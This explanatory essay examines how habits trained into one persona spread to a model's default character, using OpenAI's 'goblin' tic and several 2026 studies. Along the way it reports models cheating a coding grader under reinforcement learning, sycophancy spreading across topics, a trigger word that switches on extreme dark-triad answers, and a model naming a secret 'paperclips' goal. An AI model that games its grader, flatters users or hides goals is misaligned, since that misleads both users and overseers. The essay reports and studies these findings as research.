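These judges seem to have favored different things: a familiar temperament, honesty about being an AI, and, in the dialogue experiment, length and politeness. Only the first preference would lead directly to caricature. To find out how common that preference is, researchers could edit real passages by an author so that a salient marker departs from the norm by half, one, one and a half or two times the author's usual amount. They could then ask model judges which version is most faithful, as psychologists did with photographs of famous faces. A judge that consistently chose one of the two exaggerated versions would be likely to teach a model to exaggerate.

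## Whether a trained persona's habits spread to the model's default character

A developer who trains a persona into a model usually wants it to appear only on request. But the training changes the same model that answers everyone else, so a habit learned under one persona can carry over into answers to people who never asked for that persona. The best-documented case of this carry-over involves the word "goblin".

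### Goblins in ChatGPT

In November 2025, users complained that OpenAI's new model, GPT-5.1, was oddly familiar with them, so the company checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to count those too. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175 percent after the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52 percent. The words appeared in metaphors, and the increases didn't look especially alarming.

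A few months later, GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins and other creatures even more often, especially with users who had chosen ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. The prompt for that personality described "an unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and told the model to undercut pretension with playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its mentions of "goblin".

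| Responses | Share of all responses | Share of "goblin" mentions | Mentions per response, relative to ChatGPT's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nerdy | 2.5% | 66.7% | 66.7 / 2.5 = 26.7 |
| All others | 97.5% | 33.3% | 33.3 / 97.5 = 0.34 |

Nerdy responses used the word "goblin" about 78 times as often, on average, as other responses (26.7 divided by 0.34). OpenAI reasoned that if the word had simply become popular online, its use would have spread more evenly.

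To find the cause, OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs the model had produced for the same tasks during reinforcement learning. In 76.2 percent of the datasets in the audit, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to give higher scores to outputs with "goblin" or "gremlin" than to outputs without them. OpenAI didn't publish the size of this bonus, but reinforcement learning can turn even a small, consistent bonus into a common habit.

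That explained the goblins in Nerdy responses but not those in other responses, since OpenAI had applied the reward only under the Nerdy prompt. So the company tracked how often both words appeared during training, with and without the prompt. As mentions increased under the Nerdy prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it.

OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026, removed the reward that favored goblins, and filtered training data containing creature words. It had also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. The fixes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had already started training. Employees who tested it in Codex noticed the goblins immediately, so the company added an instruction to Codex's prompt. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* prints the instruction, which bans talk of goblins,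 raccoons or any other creatures unless they are clearly relevant to the user's question.

### A by-product of playfulness

The matching proportional increases are the best evidence of carry-over. Suppose the model originally mentions goblins in 1 percent of Nerdy outputs and 0.013 percent of other outputs, and training multiplies both rates by ten. The Nerdy rate rises by 9 percentage points, while the other rate rises by only about a tenth of a point. We would expect equal proportional increases like these if training made "goblin" more likely in general, not just after the Nerdy prompt. On a service as widely used as ChatGPT, even a tenth of a percentage point adds a large number of mentions.

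If the two rates rose by about the same factor, that training probably didn't create the 78-fold gap between them. The gap could come from a prompt that encourages playfulness, from earlier training, or from the users, because people who choose a nerdy assistant may ask more questions about fantasy games.

OpenAI's investigation didn't compare the model with a copy trained without the Nerdy reward, so something else in training could have encouraged mentions of creatures under every prompt. Carry-over from the Nerdy persona is still the most likely explanation, because the audit singled out that reward and the rise in creature mentions without the Nerdy prompt followed the rise with it.

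It is much less clear that the model was exaggerating a nerd. The parts of the Nerdy prompt that OpenAI quotes ask for playfulness and enthusiasm about science, not for references to creatures. The reward was meant to favor a playful style but happened to favor mentions of goblins too. k is meaningless here unless real nerdy mentors say "goblin" noticeably more often than other people do. Once the word spread to answers from every personality, the result was closer to the cartoons Perkins imagined, in which every nose gets longer.

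OpenAI's counts also don't show how much of the persona spread. The default character may have picked up only a few words, or it may have become more playful in general. The mentions of trolls and pigeons suggest that the habit was broader than a single word, but it may still have been limited to metaphors about creatures. Counting jokes, puns and asides in answers without the Nerdy prompt would help to distinguish these possibilities.

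### From one model to the next

GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it used "goblin" and "gremlin" more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI suspects a feedback loop in which reinforcement learning rewards some outputs that contain the tic, so the model produces more of them. Developers then use some of the model's outputs for supervised fine-tuning, which teaches the tic again as part of the model's ordinary speech. GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data contained many examples with the two words.

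But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the faulty reward, so the reward could have affected it directly. OpenAI didn't test the two causes separately.

Training a model on reused outputs could spread a persona's habit even if the model copied its examples perfectly. Suppose developers collected examples in the same proportions as ChatGPT's traffic and removed the persona prompts. The Nerdy persona produced only 2.5 percent of responses, but it mentioned goblins so often that the average ChatGPT response had nearly three times as many as the average response outside Nerdy (1 / 0.34). A model that learned this mixture as its default style would therefore nearly triple its goblin rate. OpenAI doesn't say whether its examples kept their prompts, so this calculation only illustrates how large the effect could be.

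Filtering out the words may not remove everything a model learns from another model's outputs. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work on "subliminal learning", in which a model picked up another model's behavior from number sequences the other had generated.

Habits can also reach later models through published text. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, cite an estimate that language models had processed at least 13.5 percent of the biomedical abstracts published in 2024. Any model pre-trained on those abstracts learns partly from earlier models' prose. Marks and colleagues think information about earlier chatbots also influences the personas of current ones.

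It is hard to say how often verbal tics pass from one model generation to the next. Wu and colleagues reviewed the evidence on eight developers' models up to October 1, 2026, and found few comparable measurements for the newest releases. Some users complained of dense or repetitive prose, while others praised clearer writing. The review defines a verbal tic as a recurring expression that has little to do with what the conversation needs, and it recommends counting both how often a tic appears and how often it is unwarranted. The second count matters in cases like OpenAI's frogs, because a model helping with biology homework should mention frogs.

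### Habits that stay with their persona

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) recreated the goblins in two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B. They had a model answer thousands of ordinary questions and mention a goblin in every answer. When asked the time in Perth, for example, it offered ancient goblin wisdom about time. They then fine-tuned copies of the small models on these answers, each under a different system prompt, and tested every copy under its own prompt and the others.

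Training under the generic prompt "You are a helpful assistant" spread the habit of mentioning goblins widely to other prompts. Qwen mentioned them in 56 percent of its answers under that prompt and 39 percent under the others. Training under persona prompts barely spread the habit. On average, the models mentioned goblins in 63.8 percent of answers under the training prompt, but in only 0.4 percent under other prompts.

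One of the persona prompts was the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt. It confined the habit about as well as the others did, with a gap of 61.9 percentage points. So the habit barely spread beyond the persona here, although it did spread at OpenAI with the same word and nearly the same persona.

Part of the disagreement comes from how the two groups measured carry-over. In the confined models, mentions of goblins were about 160 times as common under the training prompt as elsewhere (63.8 / 0.4). In ChatGPT, they were 78 times as common in Nerdy responses as in others. If 10 percent of Nerdy responses had mentioned goblins, about 0.13 percent of other responses would have too, and a researcher who subtracted one rate from the other would have called the habit confined. OpenAI noticed the goblins in other responses because so many people use ChatGPT.

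A model's earlier training matters too. Zhao and colleagues trained some models on goblins under the default prompt, with no added system message, then trained them again under a persona prompt.

| Goblin training | Under the persona prompt | Under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Default prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| Persona prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| Default prompt, then persona prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

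A fresh model trained on the persona almost never mentioned goblins under other prompts. In a model whose default character already mentioned goblins often, the same training raised the share of answers that did so under other prompts from 46.4 to 68.0 percent. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 may have been more like the second model, because ChatGPT was already mentioning goblins more often by GPT-5.1. But the small models learned by copying examples instead of from rewards, and those that already had the habit mentioned goblins in nearly half of their answers before persona training, which must be far more often than ChatGPT ever did.

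Training a model on one habit can also help a different habit spread when the model learns it later. Goblin training under the default prompt made sycophancy that models later learned under persona prompts less confined to those prompts. The gap in sycophancy between the training prompt and other prompts shrank from 20.7 points to 7.4.

To explain these results, Zhao and colleagues propose that a default persona influences the model's behavior under every prompt, so training under a prompt that elicits something close to the default changes that shared persona and spreads the habit. To test this, they measured how far each prompt moved the model's activations from their default state before any goblin training. Across four behaviors, habits learned under more distant prompts tended to stay more confined, with average correlations of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

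They also replaced some of the trained models' activations with those of the untrained model. Habits confined to the persona weakened most when the activations at the system prompt were replaced. Habits that spread more widely depended more on the tokens that introduce every reply, which are the same whatever the system prompt says. This supports the idea of a shared default, although the correlations are too loose for distance to predict exactly how far a habit will spread.

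How far a habit spreads also depends on the habit. After training, the models were sycophantic 67.1 percent of the time under persona prompts and 46.1 percent of the time under other prompts. Mukherjee and colleagues found that sycophancy also spread easily between topics. Models trained to flatter users who asked legal questions flattered users who asked about finance or sports at about the same rate. Unsafe advice, such as telling people to ignore a medical problem, was usually less common outside the training setting than within it.

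Those experiments varied the topic, not the persona prompt, but they show how hard it is to limit the spread of a trained behavior. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly reduced the spread by weakening the behavior on all topics. Training only the model's last few layers was more selective, letting it learn to give unsafe advice on one topic with less spread to others.

Developers can also confine a habit deliberately. Zhao and colleagues added a penalty for any change in how the model responds to the default prompt. When they trained Qwen again under the "helpful assistant" prompt with this penalty, the share of answers with goblins fell from 39.4 to 4.5 percent under other prompts and rose slightly under the training prompt.

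A persona can be extreme even when it appears only in response to a trigger. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), a model scored low on Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy until the researchers put an invented trigger word in its system prompt. All three scores then rose nearly to the top of the scale. Each score is the share of multiple-choice questions on which the model picks the answer typical of the trait, so with the trigger it picked that answer almost every time, a consistency few unpleasant people show.

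Telling a model to stop a trained habit is less reliable than confining the habit during training. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen, without a system prompt, to accept harmful requests. An explicit instruction to refuse them cut its acceptance rate from 100 percent to 26.2 percent, but the original model had accepted none. OpenAI's instruction to Codex could similarly prevent most mentions of goblins without removing the model's tendency to produce them.

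### Traits copied from characters in stories

A model can pick up habits from a persona it has never played. *Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned models on short synthetic stories about human characters and tested the models' default character, the AI assistant, in ordinary conversations. In one experiment, half of the 8,000 stories featured a helpful character and half a dismissive one. When told not to do something, the helpful character started talking about bees and the dismissive one about crows.

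An assistant has no reason to bring up bees when a user says "don't edit this", so if it does, the habit probably came from the helpful character. The researchers also trained models on stories with the bees and crows swapped, in case one animal was easier to learn. They used the same design with other pairs of characters.

| Characters compared | Assistant used the first character's tracer | Assistant used the second character's tracer |
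|---|---|---|
| Helpful and dismissive | About 50% | About 10% |
| Giving help and asking for help | About 30% | About 20% |
| From elite and non-elite universities | 49.6% | 21.7% |

The assistant adopted more habits from characters who resembled it. When a system prompt made the assistant dismissive, the preference reversed and it used the dismissive character's tracer habit more often. So the model had learned both habits, and the persona it was playing affected which one appeared.

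The university result is stranger because nobody had trained the assistant to present itself as a Yale graduate. The stories mentioned universities only in details such as sweatshirts and mugs, and the researchers filled in the names last, so the two groups of characters were otherwise alike. The researchers suggest that the model represents its assistant as similar to people from elite universities, perhaps because the assistant is an expert on many subjects.

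None of these traits was stronger in the assistant than in the source. In every story where someone told the helpful character not to do something, it talked about bees. The assistant did so about half the time. Since an untrained assistant would almost never mention bees, k is about 0.5 for the helpful character and 0.1 for the dismissive one.

Half of the stories taught the model to respond with crows instead, so 100 percent may be too high a target. An assistant that copied an even mixture of the two characters would use each tracer 50 percent of the time. The assistant used the helpful character's tracer at that rate and the dismissive character's much less often, so it did not overshoot by this standard either. But the researchers counted only whether an answer clearly showed the tracer, so the assistant could still have talked about bees for longer than the characters did.

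In another of the experiments, GPT-4.1 showed a habit less often than the characters in its training stories did. In 100 of the 6,000 stories, or 1.7 percent, a helpful character gave subtly harmful advice after an insult. The trained model gave harmful advice in 16 percent of conversations with rude users and in none with polite ones. This could easily be mistaken for amplification, because 16 percent is more than nine times 1.7 percent. But the insults occurred only in those 100 stories, and every one led to harmful advice, so the correct target is 100 percent of conversations with an insult. A model trained only on the harmless stories gave harmful advice to rude users 0.9 percent of the time, so k is (16 − 0.9) / (100 − 0.9), or about 0.15.

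The assistant also acquired preferences that the characters never stated. In some stories, a character gave good advice about spreadsheets while their body language suggested that they disliked them. After training on these stories, Kimi-K2.6 chose a spreadsheet task over an emotional-support task 16 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent after neutral stories and 66 percent after stories about characters who liked spreadsheets. We can't calculate k here, because nobody measured how often the characters would have made the same choice.

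Resemblance might help explain why Nerdy's goblins spread, since a wise and playful mentor is fairly close to a helpful assistant. But the goblins barely spread in the small models trained under the opening sentence of the Nerdy prompt, so resemblance can't be the whole explanation. The effect in *Story Imprinting* may also be smaller in practice. When the researchers mixed the stories with other text, as in pre-training, the rival characters' habits transferred much more weakly.

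### The default character as a learned persona

Carry-over is less surprising if the default character is itself a persona. According to the persona selection model proposed by Marks and colleagues, post-training selects and refines one character, the Assistant, from the many that a model learned to simulate in pre-training. A Nerdy mentor and the default Assistant would then share many of the same mechanisms, so changing one could easily change the other.

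Research on models' activations gives this view some support. Lu and colleagues found a direction in activation space, the "Assistant Axis", that separates the default character from other roles. Marks and colleagues note that this direction exists before post-training, when it seems to represent helpful, professional people. They also cite earlier work on persona vectors, which are directions associated with traits such as sycophancy. That work found that persona prompts and training can shift a model along the same directions.

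Post-training seems to adjust these traits more than it creates them, since directions from early pre-training can still steer a finished chatbot. Moskvoretskii and colleagues followed OLMo-3 through its stages of post-training and found that supervised fine-tuning made the model harder to steer toward impoliteness, while most of the suppression of evil and sycophancy came from preference training.

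*Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes the Assistant, the model's default character, as a privileged persona rather than one role among many, because post-training shifts so much weight toward it. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that the default affects behavior even under other prompts.

The persona selection model also predicts which habits should spread, because it holds that training on an answer makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give it. A model trained to write insecure code becomes more malicious in general, but not if the prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, because then it is just following instructions. This suggests that the model learned goblins as a trait of the Assistant because the Nerdy prompt asked for playfulness but not for goblins. Asking for creature metaphors during training might have kept them within the persona.

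Inoculation prompting has had mixed results as a remedy. Zhao and colleagues tried it in reinforcement learning on coding problems where the model could cheat the grader. Without inoculation prompting, the trained model cheated on 41.8 percent of problems under the default prompt. When the training prompt described the loophole and permitted its use, that rate averaged 23.3 percent but varied widely between runs.

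A learned default could also inherit caricatures. Marks and colleagues began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with an unfinished sentence about not revealing its secret goal, and the model completed it with "making paperclips". The researchers' text had already implied that the model had a secret goal, but not what the goal was. Paperclips are a stock example in stories and arguments about AI takeover, and it is hard to see how Anthropic's training would have rewarded that goal. The researchers call this caricatured AI behavior. Under the definition of caricature used for portraits, it is closer to a stereotype, because there is no population of real AIs with secret goals to exaggerate.

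The bees and crows are harder to explain on this view. *Story Imprinting* points out that the stories are about other people, so they aren't direct evidence about the Assistant, and that a quirk like changing the subject to bees probably doesn't belong to any character from pre-training. The researchers propose a more mechanical explanation, in which a user saying "don't" puts the model in an internal state similar to its state at the same point in the stories, so the same response follows. The resemblance is greater if the character in the story has been behaving like an assistant.

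Some model behavior also doesn't look like that of any character. Claude Haiku 4.5, asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, said no, then yes, and apologized for the confusion. Marks and colleagues think the model was trying to portray a coherent Assistant and failing, as an actor might when given contradictory stage directions. That may be right, but evidence against the theory is hard to find if any unhuman behavior can count as a failed performance. They say they are unsure how complete the theory is.

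*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, a forum essay mostly about superintelligence, objects that reasoning models rely on skills that have little to do with personas. A model may generate an answer, write "wait", try again and pick the better result, whatever character it is playing. Reinforcement learning could strengthen such routines without selecting a different persona. A verbal tic might also spread without a change of persona, because training made a word more likely.

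Philosophers also disagree about what it means for a model to have a persona. *Fictionalism about Personas* defends the view that the model generates a fictional character, rather than simulating the persona or having the persona's mental states. The choice between these views matters for questions about AI minds, but it makes no obvious difference to how often we should expect a trained persona's habits to appear in the model's default character.

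The default character can also affect how a model writes other speakers. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user was about to flip a coin. Claude was to solve a probability problem if it landed heads and help poison a city's water if it landed tails. When asked to continue the user's message, the model wrote "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. Across many versions of this test, the pre-trained model behind it gave the two outcomes roughly equal probability. Training the Assistant had changed what the model wrote as the user, much as models keep some of their own style when they imitate an author.
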